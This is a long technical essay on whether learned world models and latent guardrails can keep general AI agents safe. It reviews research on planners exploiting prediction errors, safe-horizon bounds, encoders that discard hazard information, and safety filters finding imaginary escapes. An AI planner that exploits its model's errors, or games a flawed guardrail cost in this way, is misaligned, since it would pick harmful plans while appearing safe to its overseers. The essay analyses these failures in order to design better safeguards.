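If the model is unbiased for every fixed plan, its error on the best plan, $e(a^*)$, averages zero, so the planner on average overestimates its chosen plan by at least as much as it loses by missing the best one. Qu and colleagues show that this loss can't exceed the sum of the errors on two plans, the chosen one and the best one. A low average error over all plans is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the planner doesn't choose plans at random.

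Assuming that errors are independent usually overstates the effect. Two nearly identical arm movements will get nearly identical errors, so a thousand small variations on one plan may contain only a handful of separate chances for a large underestimate. Suppose each error combines a part shared by all plans with a smaller part specific to that plan, so that the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.75. The lowest prediction among 1,000 plans then averages 0.51 instead of 0.03. If the correlation were perfect, every plan would have the same error and extra search would do no harm.

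Searching less reduces the harm from independent errors, but not from an error that all plans share. In the same example, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.26, and about one time in 44 it lowers every predicted cost by 0.52 or more. Every plan's predicted cost is then about half its true cost before the planner compares any plans, and the lowest of the thousand predictions is around zero.

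### Why no imperfect model is free of it

The scald example depends on errors being random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks what holds for any model that is not perfect. It compares policies, meaning rules that give the probability of each action in each state. Let $J_{T}(\pi)$ be the discounted total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average in the real world $T$, and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ the total that the model $\hat T$ predicts. A guardrail cost counts as negative reward. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

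$$J_{T}(\pi)>J_{T}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi')>J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

For example, carrying the mug slowly may be better in reality, while the model ranks carrying it quickly higher. Only the ranking matters, so a model whose predicted totals are all too high but correctly ranked is not exploitable.

By the main theorem, such a reversed pair always exists if the set of policies contains some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. The theorem excludes two degenerate cases: a model or world in which every policy earns the same total, and a model that ranks every policy correctly.

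One can picture the proof as comparing two landscapes over a map of policies, where height is the real total in one and the predicted total in the other. If the steepest way up differs between them at some point, then some direction leads up in the real landscape and down in the predicted one. Small steps forwards and backwards along that direction give two policies that the model ranks the wrong way round. To avoid this, both landscapes would need the same uphill direction everywhere, and then they would rank all policies alike. The theorem also holds when only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are allowed, so a designer can't avoid the problem by ruling out unusual behaviour.

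The result is less clear for a finite list of policies, which matters because many robot planners score a fixed number of candidates. The paper gives no general condition under which an imperfect model would rank a finite list safely. But its counterexample, a task with three policies that every possible model ranks correctly, gives little cause for concern. An imperfect model may well rank a particular short list without a mistake.

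The definition adapts an earlier one by Joar Skalse and colleagues for reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a flawed reward and badly on the intended one. In model exploitation, the error is in the predictions rather than the objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a bad model reverses the ranking of a pair, some wrong reward would cause the same reversal under a perfect model. The converse is false. If the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, swapping the rewards of two buttons reverses their ranking, but no error in predicting what happens afterwards could do so.

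Freezing the guardrail term, as LeCun proposes, protects it from being rewritten during training. But an error in the world model can still make the agent prefer the wrong plan, just as a rewritten guardrail could, and the error can't be detected from the frozen formula.

### The safe horizon

Because tiny reversals are harmless, the paper also defines a tolerant version. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some pair is reversed and the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ both in reality and in the model. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no pair is reversed by that much as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

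$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, for example, the effective horizon is 10 steps. The model error $\delta$ is a worst-case bound, meaning that for every state and action, the predicted probability of any set of next states is off by at most $\delta$.

With a tolerance of 0.1 and a model error of 0.001, the formula gives a safe horizon of $(1.1+\sqrt{0.81+400})/2$, or about 10.6 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 raises it to about 32. The kitchen robot takes ten steps a second, so these horizons last roughly one second and three seconds. The safe horizon grows only with the square root of accuracy, so planning ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times more accurate. Planning an hour ahead would require an error below one in ten billion.

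The tolerance in this calculation stays fixed while the possible total reward grows with the horizon. If the designer instead accepts reversals of up to 1 per cent of the largest possible total, the same calculation allows about 11 steps at an error of 0.001 and 102 at 0.0001. That standard is reasonable for task performance but suits guardrails less well, because a scald is no less serious in a long plan.

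The bound is tight, so nobody can guarantee a longer horizon for every model with that error. Suppose a robot earns one point for each step on which the mug is intact. One grip is safe, and the other has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the mug at each step. The model swaps the two grips. At an effective horizon of 10.6 steps, the wrong choice loses 0.1 points. At 100 steps it loses 9 of 100 possible points, and at 1,000 steps it loses half. Many other models with the same error would be safe at much longer horizons.

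The theorems prove that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the reversal is large or dangerous. The two policies may differ by a millionth, or both may be safe. The proofs also assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent knows which state it is in. A robot with a camera meets none of these conditions, and a general agent wouldn't either.

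### How often planners find the errors

Evidence from robot and simulation experiments is mixed. In *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a monitor watches a robot arm controlled by an existing policy, and a planner intervenes when progress stalls. In 3,000 paired simulated trials, the planner rescued 369 runs that would have failed and spoiled 102 that would have succeeded. On one task, the world model predicted successful grasps of a thin wine bottle when the gripper actually failed, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Crosby and colleagues attribute the harm to needless interventions by the monitor and to the planner's exploitation of the world model, but they don't say how many of the 102 spoiled runs each caused.

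Other experiments found little exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on the task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright, and the differences were small. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether planners that follow gradients do worse than planners that try random samples, since gradients can lead straight towards an error. All the planners were too optimistic by nearly the same amount, 2.05 to 2.19 points of return with a horizon of 10 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30 steps. Most of this optimism would be expected from the way the value function was trained.

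More search can also help. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) raised the number of candidate plans for LeWorldModel, a small world model that LeCun helped to develop, from 300 to as many as 6,000. Success in a simulated maze rose from 54 to 74 per cent and then levelled off. This is fair evidence that stronger planning does not always end in disaster. But the experiment measured success at reaching a goal, and a planner can reach more goals while its rare failures become more dangerous.

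None of these tests had a guardrail that blocked plans with much better task scores. A general agent would choose the plan with the lowest sum of task and guardrail costs, so a guardrail error is most likely to change its choice when the wrongly permitted plan has a large task gain. An agent with an easy, harmless way to do its job has little to gain from such an error. The risk should be greatest where the guardrail rules out the plans that score best on the task.

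### The safety policy can exploit the model too

A separate safety filter pursues no task, but it is still vulnerable to the world model's errors because its backup policy also learns, inside that model, to select actions by their predicted outcomes. Suppose ten actions are available, all lead to failure with a true safety value of −0.1, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest estimate, which the safety Bellman equation uses, then averages 0.36. If the state looks safe at present, the filter will usually classify it as escapable, and the same selection happens again at every earlier step. A single false escape had this effect in Seo and colleagues' toy car example, where the model wrongly moved the car to a safe spot after it entered the rectangle.

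*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) tested plain filters on a simulated robot arm that tilts one block to slide a second block onto a third. Friction, weight and bounciness varied from run to run. With one task policy, the robot failed in 54 per cent of runs whether the plain filter was on or off. It failed in 82 per cent of the runs in which the filter intervened. On average, the filter rated the robot's state as less safe after intervening than before.

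Some of this was due to chance variation in friction, because the plain filter judges an action by its average outcome. Seo and Bajcsy repeated the experiment with fixed physics and newly trained models. The plain filter cut failures from 56 to 39 per cent, and a filter that allowed for errors in the predictions cut them to 18 per cent. Part of the plain filter's overconfidence evidently came from errors in the world model rather than from variation in friction.

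They also tested for false escapes directly. For a toy car whose steering sometimes reversed, they let an optimizer choose both the steering and, within limits, the next latent state to make the car as safe as possible. When the limits included a rule against latent states unlike the training data, the resulting filter missed 6 per cent of the unsafe states. Without the rule it missed 32 per cent, because the optimizer found imaginary escapes from every state except failure itself. The test shows that false escapes lie close to the model's normal predictions, but it doesn't show that an ordinary backup policy would reach them, since such a policy chooses only actions and has much less freedom.

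Their remedy is to train the safety policy against an opponent. A second network looks for the worst plausible outcome of each action, and the safety policy learns to choose actions that survive it:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim f(\cdot\mid z,a)}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

As before, $\ell$ is the safety margin of latent state $z$. The set $\mathcal F$ contains versions of the world model that stay close to its original predictions and avoid unfamiliar latent states. The method cut failures from 44 to 13 per cent on a real robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate.

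The opponent can exploit the model as well. When Seo and Bajcsy removed the rule against unfamiliar states in the block task, the opponent found impossible disasters for every action, and task success fell to zero. A planner that prepares for the worst of its predicted futures, which LeCun's slides allow, would need a similar rule to avoid paralysis. The remedy also can't protect against an outcome that the world model never learned to represent.

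### What the remedies would cost a general agent

Roboticists have several ways to limit exploitation. Most planners replan constantly, and SAFER's car does so ten times a second. Each new camera image corrects predictions that have drifted, so an error about the far end of a plan seldom does damage. This works when an error becomes visible before it causes harm, but not when the first action is harmful, such as sending a payment or giving a drug. Replanning also doesn't remove the selection effect, since every new plan is again the best-looking of many. In *Back on Track*, replanning after two actions instead of five did not improve results. A general agent can rely on frequent replanning wherever feedback is quick and its actions are reversible, but many long-range tasks include steps with slow feedback and irreversible effects.

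Short rollouts keep the model's errors from building up. SAFER's car looks 1.6 seconds ahead, and *Dream-MPC* attributes its small prediction gap partly to a short horizon. But entering a junction often has consequences beyond those 1.6 seconds, so the car adds a learned estimate of the value of everything that follows. An expert driver in the simulator supplies the training targets for that estimate. LeCun's agent would rely on its critic in the same way, but for most open-ended tasks no expert could label every situation with its correct long-run value.

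Hierarchy is a better answer for a defender of the proposal, because the safe-horizon formula limits the number of steps, not the number of seconds. If a high-level model could predict the result of "go to the airport" with an error of 0.001, ten such steps could cover a trip to Paris. Nobody has shown that a model can predict such coarse steps so accurately, and there are early signs of trouble. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports earlier work on a two-level version of LeWorldModel in which the search over large steps exploited errors in the high-level predictor. The response was to keep the search close to the training data.

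High-level planners can also choose subgoals that the agent cannot reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) studied a small computer game in which an agent must collect a sword and a shield before meeting a monster. Planners sometimes chose subgoals that were never reachable, or that no longer were, such as being without the sword after the agent had permanently acquired it. Adding an evaluator that estimates how many steps a subgoal would take, and rejects those that look impossible, reduced such plans considerably. The evaluator learns from the false subgoals themselves and from the agent's attempts. An agent can make thousands of attempts in a game but may get only one at negotiating a particular contract.

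Another remedy is to search only near known behaviour. SAFER's planner compares 135 candidates in each round, always including the movement a policy trained on expert driving would make and slight variations on it. *Back on Track* varies the existing policy's actions only in directions that are common in recorded data. When Crosby and colleagues replaced these with generic smooth variations, average success on four tasks fell from 80.9 to 76.2 per cent. They say their restriction reduces exploitation of the world model's errors but doesn't eliminate it.

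An agent confined to familiar plans, however, can hardly do better than the behaviour it imitates. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for driving or routine office work, where people have left plenty of competent examples. But LeCun argued for costs over prescribed behaviour because they let an agent find a new solution when the usual one fails, and restricting the agent to familiar plans removes much of that advantage. If the agent is meant to look for new drugs or business strategies, the restriction defeats most of its purpose.

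Qu and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by broadening the training data. They let bad drivers crash in a simulator and have an expert label what the driver should have done at each moment, so that the model learns what mistakes lead to. This method suits dangers that engineers can stage thousands of times, such as late braking, but not a financial panic or the gradual loss of a hospital's expertise.

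Finally, a designer can penalise uncertain predictions, as UNISafe does with ensemble disagreement. *When World Models Lie* also re-estimates the model's error while the robot is moving, then plans for the worst case within that error. For a general agent, it is hard to choose the size of the penalty. In the scald example, all 1,000 plans are equally uncertain. Adding 0.97 to each predicted cost would bring the lowest back to its true average of 1, but a perfectly safe plan would then also score 0.97, and a strict limit would block it. With only ten plans, a penalty of 0.46 would be enough. A stronger search therefore needs a larger penalty, which blocks more safe plans. A penalty that falls mainly on the wrong predictions would avoid most of this blocking, but it requires uncertainty estimates that are high where the model is wrong.

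## Can a guardrail see danger in the model's internal state?

A guardrail can fail even when the world model predicts well, because the cost depends on the latent state, which may not represent the hazard. Suppose the kitchen robot is about to set down a hot mug where a child's hand is resting on the table. The encoder learned from recordings in which hands on the table were rare. If it produces the same two hundred numbers with and without the hand, the world model predicts the same futures in both cases and the guardrail gives them the same cost. The guardrail must then either let the robot put the mug on the hand or stop it from using the table even when it is empty.

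Mootz and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let $E$ be the encoder, $y$ and $y'$ two observations, and $G$ any function of the latent state and a proposed action $a$:

$$E(y)=E(y')\;\Rightarrow\;G(E(y),a)=G(E(y'),a)\quad\text{for every } a$$

The proposition follows because $G$ receives the same inputs in both cases. It holds whether $G$ is a handwritten cost, a trained classifier or the safety value $V$. If the action is harmful in one situation and safe in the other, $G$ is wrong about at least one of them. The proposition also applies to sensors, because two situations that produce identical observations have identical latent states under every encoder. A second encoder can therefore recover information that the first one dropped, but not information that the camera never recorded.

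An encoder can discard details that a guardrail needs, because nobody specifies which details are relevant. Advocates of the proposal can answer that a good encoder drops only what doesn't matter, and LeCun (2022) describes one that produces "an abstract representation from which irrelevant details have been eliminated". But LeCun also writes that the architectures of the encoder and predictor implicitly determine what is left out, and that training balances how complete the representation is against how predictable it is. In his example of a car journey, a high-level model can ignore other cars and traffic signals and still predict roughly when the car will arrive. A guardrail at that level could not respond to a red light. The lower levels keep such details, so a guardrail against collisions belongs there. A guardrail against harm that builds up over a year is harder to place, because only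 the abstract levels predict that far ahead.

### What standard training can discard

LeCun's preferred world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the next latent state and never tries to reconstruct the picture. Training on prediction alone has a trivial solution: the encoder maps every picture to the same point, and the prediction error is zero. Designers therefore add a second term, a regularizer that keeps the latent states spread out. The model described in *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses exactly these two terms:

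$$\mathcal L=\big\|P(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2+\lambda\,R(z)$$

Here $P$ is the predictor, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $R$ measures how far the latent states are from a standard normal distribution. The first term is an average over the training recordings.

LeCun himself co-authored the clearest proof that this isn't enough. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) shows that both terms can reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable direction of the system. In an unstable direction, a small deviation grows unless corrected, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a palm.

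Their smallest example has two quantities, an unstable $u$ and a stable $s$. Before they mix the two together to imitate a camera, the equations are

$$u_{t+1}=1.25\,u_t+a_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=0.85\,s_t+0.6\,a_t$$

With no action, $u$ grows by a quarter at every step and $s$ shrinks by 15 per cent. Suppose the recorded values of $s$ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the latent state has room for one number. Let the encoder keep only $s$ and rescale it, so that $z=s/0.3$. The next latent state is then

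$$z_{t+1}=0.85\,z_t+2\,a_t$$

A linear predictor can learn this rule exactly, so the prediction error is zero. The latent states follow a standard normal distribution, so the regularizer is at its minimum too. The training loss is therefore as low as possible for any $\lambda$, even though the model doesn't represent $u$. If the robot does nothing, $u$ grows from 0.01 to 0.87 after 20 steps and 8.1 after 30. Meanwhile, $z$ drifts towards zero, so the system appears to be settling down.

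No controller that uses only latent states can make up for the loss. If two starting points differ only in $u$, their latent states agree, so such a controller chooses the same first action for both. The next latent states then agree too, as do all later actions and latent states. The difference in $u$ grows by a quarter each step, so the controller can't bring both systems to rest. Toso and colleagues prove that, for linear systems of this kind, a controller can stabilize the system from its latent states if and only if those states reveal every direction that doesn't die away by itself. A guardrail cost on $u$ could not distinguish the two systems either.

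The construction requires that the latent state have fewer variables than the system and that $s$ not depend on $u$. The first condition will hold for any agent that models the outside world. The second matters because if a large $u$ disturbed $s$, dropping $u$ would make $s$ harder to predict, so training would favor keeping $u$. By extension, a prediction objective rewards an agent least for representing harms that never affect anything else it predicts, such as losses to outsiders who don't appear in its records again. This extrapolates from a two-variable system, but the logic doesn't depend on the number of variables.

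An encoder that kept only $u$ could score equally well, provided the recorded values of $u$ were also normally distributed. The objective therefore doesn't favor harmful omissions, and whether one occurs depends on other factors, including the data. Toso and colleagues gave $u$ an initial spread of 0.01 and $s$ a spread of 0.3, because a policy that avoids accidents rarely produces large deviations in the dangerous direction. Logs of competent office work or hospital care would have the same bias.

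The proof shows that such minima exist, but it doesn't show that training usually ends in one. Experiments with neural networks have had mixed results. Toso and colleagues trained world models on a cart that balances a pole, then computed a linear feedback controller from each model. With the standard objective, the controller failed to keep the pole up in all ten trials. But planners that search over action sequences and replan succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of trials with the same models, so the encoder had evidently kept enough information about the pole. This was easier because the encoder received the exact position and speed of the cart and pole as well as images. LeCun's agent would use a search planner, so this result favours the proposal.

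On a simulated two-legged walker, however, the search planner failed too. With the standard objective, the walker moved forward an average of 0.06 or 0.66 metres, depending on how the predictor was trained, compared with 14.43 metres for a planner using the true simulator. The cause could be lost information or badly predicted motion. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which a JEPA keeps rich visual information but discards information about the physical consequences of actions.

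### Recovering the actions

Toso and colleagues address this by making the latent states reveal what the agent did. A decoder has to reconstruct all the actions in a short recording from the latent states at its start and end. This is called inverse dynamics because it infers actions from their outcomes. If an action moves the system in some direction and the encoder discards that direction, the decoder loses evidence about the action.

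The two-variable system shows why the decoder should reconstruct several actions at once. For a single action, the encoder that keeps only $s$ still passes, since $a_t=(z_{t+1}-0.85z_t)/2$. Over two steps the relation becomes

$$z_{t+2}=0.7225\,z_t+1.7\,a_t+2\,a_{t+1}$$

One equation can't determine two unknown actions. The encoder needs a second number, and the only thing left for it to keep is $u$.

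The general theorem is that if the decoder reconstructs every sequence of $H$ actions exactly, the encoder has kept every direction that actions can reach within $H$ steps. The proof assumes a linear system, a linear encoder and decoder, and recordings with sufficiently varied actions. Exact reconstruction also requires at least as many latent numbers as the sequence has action values, so in practice the decoder only approximates. A second theorem gives a reason why approximation may still help. Over longer sequences, the effects of actions along unstable directions grow until they dominate the rest. In the experiments, the linear controller for the pole went from no successes to ten out of ten, and the walker's average distance rose to 9.15 metres.

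The remedy has to be applied while the encoder is being trained. Toso and colleagues also tried it on frozen, pretrained image encoders, and with one of them, DINOv2, no version of the linear controller could balance the pole. They conclude that inverse dynamics cannot recover information a frozen encoder has discarded. This matters because engineers like to reuse large pretrained encoders, and *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) warns that neither training by reconstruction nor DINOv2's kind of training necessarily preserves information relevant to safety.

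A more basic limit is that inverse dynamics preserves what the agent's actions affect, and many hazards move on their own. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained an encoder with one-step inverse dynamics on pictures of two dots, one controlled by the agent and the other moving at random. The latent states varied in only as many significant directions as the agent could control, and the encoder filtered out the second dot. The paper presents this as an advantage because it removes "uncontrollable distractors". It is an advantage for many tasks, but the same filtering could remove a toddler wandering across the kitchen, who also moves independently of the robot's arm. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) addresses slowly changing backgrounds, which can dominate the latent state. It deliberately merges pictures that differ only in features irrelevant to the task, and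 those can include features that determine whether someone gets hurt.

### Six hundred pairs of scenes

Mootz and colleagues' maze shows this kind of loss in a trained model. Their planner's world model used Toso and colleagues' inverse-dynamics objective. Its encoder received the ball's position and velocity along with two successive pictures, and only the pictures showed the block.

To test whether the latent state contained information about the block, they built 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differ only in the block's position, which makes the same proposed action hazardous in one and safe in the other. The planner's latent states for the two scenes were about 80,000 times closer together than those for hazardous scenes from different pairs. A filter on these latent states gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting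 it in the other 116.

Researchers compared three ways of using safety labels: training a classifier on the finished latent state, adding label prediction to the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. The resulting filters all had the same 2 per cent target for accepted hazards.

| | Planner's latent state | World model also trained on labels | Separate safety encoder |
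|---|---|---|---|
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards accepted, all kinds | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards accepted, caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |

The second and third rows show how a filter can satisfy an overall limit and still miss one kind of danger. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 hazards involve the block and the rest involve walls, which never move, so the filter can avoid them by using the ball's position. A filter that accepts 15 block hazards and 3 wall hazards has accepted 1.8 per cent of all hazards but 15 per cent of those involving the block. A general agent's guardrail could likewise pass an average test because common, easily represented harms outnumber the ones its encoder fails to represent. Testers would have to measure the miss rate for each kind of harm,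 which requires a list of kinds.

The overlap measures how cautious a filter must be because of the latent state. Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells and calculate the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. If one cell holds 10 safe actions and no hazard, and another holds 30 safe actions and one hazard, the overlap is 75 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard must refuse those 30 safe actions. The trained filters can make distinctions within a cell, so they refuse far fewer. The overlap also depends on cell size. Doubling the number of groups of latent states lowers it to about 85 per cent for the planner's latent state and 37 per cent for the safety encoder, but the gap between them remains.

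The separate encoder is an improvement and adds little to the system. Its latent state has only 20 numbers against the planner's 192, and the planner and world model are unchanged. With this encoder, the ball still touched a wall in 6 per cent of episodes, compared with at most 1 per cent for the two filters that stalled most. The encoder's architecture also differed from the world model's, so the separate training may not account for the whole gain.

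More surprisingly, adding labels to the world model's training changed little. LeCun suggested a similar approach in 2022, with extra outputs trained to predict variables known to matter for the task. The labels clearly contained enough information, because the separate encoder learned about the block from them. The prediction objective may have outweighed them. Mootz and colleagues gave the terms equal weights, so a different weighting might work. The maze result is a reason not to assume that a few safety labels will reshape a world model, but it doesn't rule the approach out.

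### Hazards the sensors barely show

No encoder could have helped in some of Kim and colleagues' experiments, because the sensors carried too little information. They measured this by asking how much an encoded picture reduces uncertainty about whether the situation is safe:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}=\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

$Y$ is the safety label and $X$ is the encoded observation. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about safety and 1 if it fully determines the label. For the wax on the hotplate, the estimated ratio was 0.22 for the ordinary camera and 0.80 for the thermal one. Much of this difference was not visible in accuracy, since a simple classifier on the ordinary camera's latent state was right 87 per cent of the time. When safe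 and unsafe pictures counted equally, its score dropped to 63 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap because the robot can't tell whether it is already violating the constraint. The bottle of rice has a prediction gap instead. The ordinary camera scored 0.96 there because spills are visible, but it doesn't show whether the bottle is full, which the robot needs to know to predict a spill. Testing the rice guardrail only on pictures of finished spills would miss this gap.

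The successful fix for the wax robot was to train the world model to reconstruct thermal images from ordinary ones. This didn't close the estimation gap, since the encoder's score stayed low, at 0.15, but it did improve the model's predictions of what the robot's actions would lead to. In held-out sequences, the camera-only model had wrongly predicted danger about 15 per cent of the time, including when the robot was lifting the pan. The extra training corrected the backup policy's choice of action but not its timing, and the temperature at which it stepped in still varied widely. A sensor available only during training can therefore help an agent learn which actions are safer without helping it judge how close it is to danger.

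The comparison between the rice and wax experiments matters for an agent that works with documents and conversations because many of its most important safety variables are hidden, like the contents of the opaque bottle. These include whether a signature is genuine, whether a customer understood the terms, and what a buyer intends to do with a chemical. A classical engineer who can't measure a known variable can still keep an estimate of it and allow for the uncertainty. Kim and colleagues point out that a learned latent state may not represent the variable at all, in which case it can't represent uncertainty about it either.

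### When the information is there but the cost misreads it

An encoder can also keep the relevant facts in a form that the cost doesn't reflect. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel that steers an agent between two rooms connected by a door. Its planner minimises the squared distance between the imagined final latent state and the latent state of the goal. This latent distance stopped rising once the agent was about 80 units from the goal and fell beyond about 120, so moving away could lower the cost. Yet a linear readout, fitted to latent states with known positions, recovered the agent's position from the latent state with an $R^2$ of 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

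Singh replaced the cost but left the encoder and predictor unchanged. The new cost came from a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two recorded pictures. With it, the system reached 49 of 50 distant goals, up from 13. This is encouraging for adding a guardrail to a finished world model, because a bad cost may be much easier to repair than a bad encoder.

The repair worked less well on the weights released by LeWorldModel's developers. The learned cost had an average error of 10.4 steps when it compared encodings of two real pictures and 18.0 steps when one of the two was an imagined state. This increase of 74 per cent compares with 3 per cent for the reproduction, whose predictor was more accurate. The imagined states had drifted away from anything the encoder produces from real pictures, and the small network had not been trained on them. Training it on imagined states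 as well cut the increase to 11 per cent, but the planner still reached only 17 of 50 goals. It reached 35 with a linear readout of position and 7 with the original cost.

A guardrail faces the same difficulty, because it too has to score imagined states. LeCun's fixed formula could penalize coffee outside the mug, but some readout must first extract the amount of spilled coffee from the latent state. If that readout learned only from real pictures, its accuracy on real pictures may be a poor guide to its accuracy during planning. Singh's result lends some support to LeCun's preference for simple cost terms, since the crude linear readout withstood the drift better than the learned network, but it comes from one toy environment, with a single training run for each model.

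Other studies find similar faults. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, report that an object's position and orientation can stay accurately readable while barely affecting latent distance. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, devised a way to locate the fault. They ran 300 action sequences from each starting point in a simulator, then scored each sequence twice, once using the model's predicted outcome and once using its encoding of the actual outcome. On a reaching task, LeWorldModel's scores had a rank correlation with physical success of 0.46 for predicted outcomes and 0.98 for actual ones, so the prediction step was distorting the ranking. On a cube task, the scores were uninformative even for actual outcomes in all five model families, so better prediction wouldn't have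 helped.

All three studies tested costs for reaching goals, not guardrails, but Min and colleagues' method would suit a guardrail well. A tester could take recordings of known accidents, encode what actually happened and compute the guardrail cost. If the cost is low, the encoder or the cost function is at fault. The tester could do this before any deployment and without a planner.

### What would a general agent's safety encoder learn from?

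A separate safety encoder is the most promising remedy for information loss in these experiments, but it doesn't fit directly into LeCun's architecture. Mootz and colleagues' filter takes the current picture and one proposed action, and estimates whether the ball will touch anything before it can brake to a halt. LeCun's planner, by contrast, scores predicted states many steps ahead. A JEPA predicts only latent states, so there are no pictures of those future states to feed into a second encoder. The safety encoder would therefore need its own predictor, which would in effect give the agent a second world model that could also make prediction errors. Without that predictor, the guardrail could check only the next action, which is useful against immediate harm but much less so against slow harm.

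Labels are the larger problem. In the maze, the simulator records every contact. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) also takes its failure labels from simulators. Kim and colleagues counted a spill when more than five grains of rice left the bottle, and overheating when the wax passed a set brightness in the thermal image. Rules like these can label thousands of examples without disagreement over what counts as a failure.

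An agent that handles a hospital's correspondence could reveal a diagnosis to an employer, mislead a patient about a risk, or gradually leave the staff unable to work without it. No instrument measures these harms. People could rate examples, leaving aside who decides what counts as harm, but raters face the same limit as encoders. Two letters that send a diagnosis to an employer may have identical wording even though only one of the patients consented, and neither a rater nor an encoder that receives only the letters can tell them apart. Adding the consent record to the input would solve this case, much as a touch sensor helped with the rice, but no record shows whether a reader will misunderstand a warning.

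Kim and colleagues used a thermal camera to train a robot that later worked without it. Complaints, audits and court findings could play a partly similar role, because they arrive too late to guide the agent's decision but could supervise its training. The encoder would learn about harms that somebody noticed and pursued, but harms that victims never discover would be labeled "safe" in the training data.

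The paired-scene test carries over more easily than the remedy. A hospital could write thousands of pairs of case files that differ only in the line about consent, and check whether the agent's latent states differ enough for a guardrail to respond. This may even be easier than with a robot, since changing a sentence takes less work than moving a block. But the test covers only distinctions that somebody thought to check. Training a safety encoder on labels alone doesn't push it to keep information the labels don't require, so it could capture even less about a new kind of harm than the general world model does.

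One recent proposal does without harm labels altogether. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, trains an encoder to recognise which states tend to follow which, using a distance that depends on direction:

$$d(x\to y)=\sum_i \max(0,\;y_i-x_i)$$

If an upright cup has the latent state $(3,\,1)$ and a tipped one $(1,\,1.5)$, the distance from upright to tipped is 0.5, and the distance back is 2. In the training recordings, cups tip over but never stand up again, so training increases the distance back without anyone labelling the accident. That distance serves as a danger score. Hu tested it in four small simulated environments, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The danger score separated irreversible events from others at 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.39 to 0.59 for the length of a step in LeWorldModel's latent space. The comparison is somewhat unfair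 to LeWorldModel, because an ordinary distance is the same in both directions and a trained readout might have done better.

Irreversibility is an attractive training signal for a general agent because designers don't have to list harms. It would cover many of the worst outcomes, including some they never considered. However, Hu's recordings came from 50,000 random actions in each environment, and nobody could let an agent act at random in a hospital to learn which events are permanent. Irreversibility is also a poor match for many social harms. Neither a diagnosis sent to an employer nor a routine appointment letter can be unsent, so a score based only on reversibility would have trouble ranking one above the other.

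## Can the guardrail itself be hardwired?

Even if the latent state contains everything a guardrail needs, designers still have to define which states are unsafe. For a toy car that must avoid a round obstacle, one line of geometry is enough:

$$\ell(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-x_0)^2+(y-y_0)^2}-r$$

The car is at $(x,y)$, and the obstacle is a circle of radius $r$ centred at $(x_0,y_0)$. The margin $\ell = \sqrt{(x-x_0)^2+(y-y_0)^2} - r$ is the car's distance from the obstacle's edge, and it is negative inside the obstacle. If the obstacle is centred at the origin and has a radius of 0.5 metres, a car at $(0.6,\,0.8)$ is 1 metre from the centre and has a margin of 0.5 metres. The formula needs no training examples and is just as accurate in places the car has never visited. A designer who freezes it knows exactly what the guardrail will penalise.

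Nobody has a comparable formula for a tower toppling, sweets spilling from a bag or a person coming to harm. A latent safety filter relies on its trained classifier instead, and the failure set consists of all the latent states to which the classifier gives a score of zero or less:

$$\mathcal F=\{z:\ \ell(z)\le 0\}$$

Engineers can build the classifier permanently into the architecture and freeze its parameters once the robot is in use. But the training examples still determine what it classifies as a failure. Suppose every labelled spill in the kitchen robot's data is coffee on a white tablecloth, and the classifier misses clear water. Freezing the parameters prevents drift, but it also means the robot will keep missing water.

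### Showing the robot a picture of the failure

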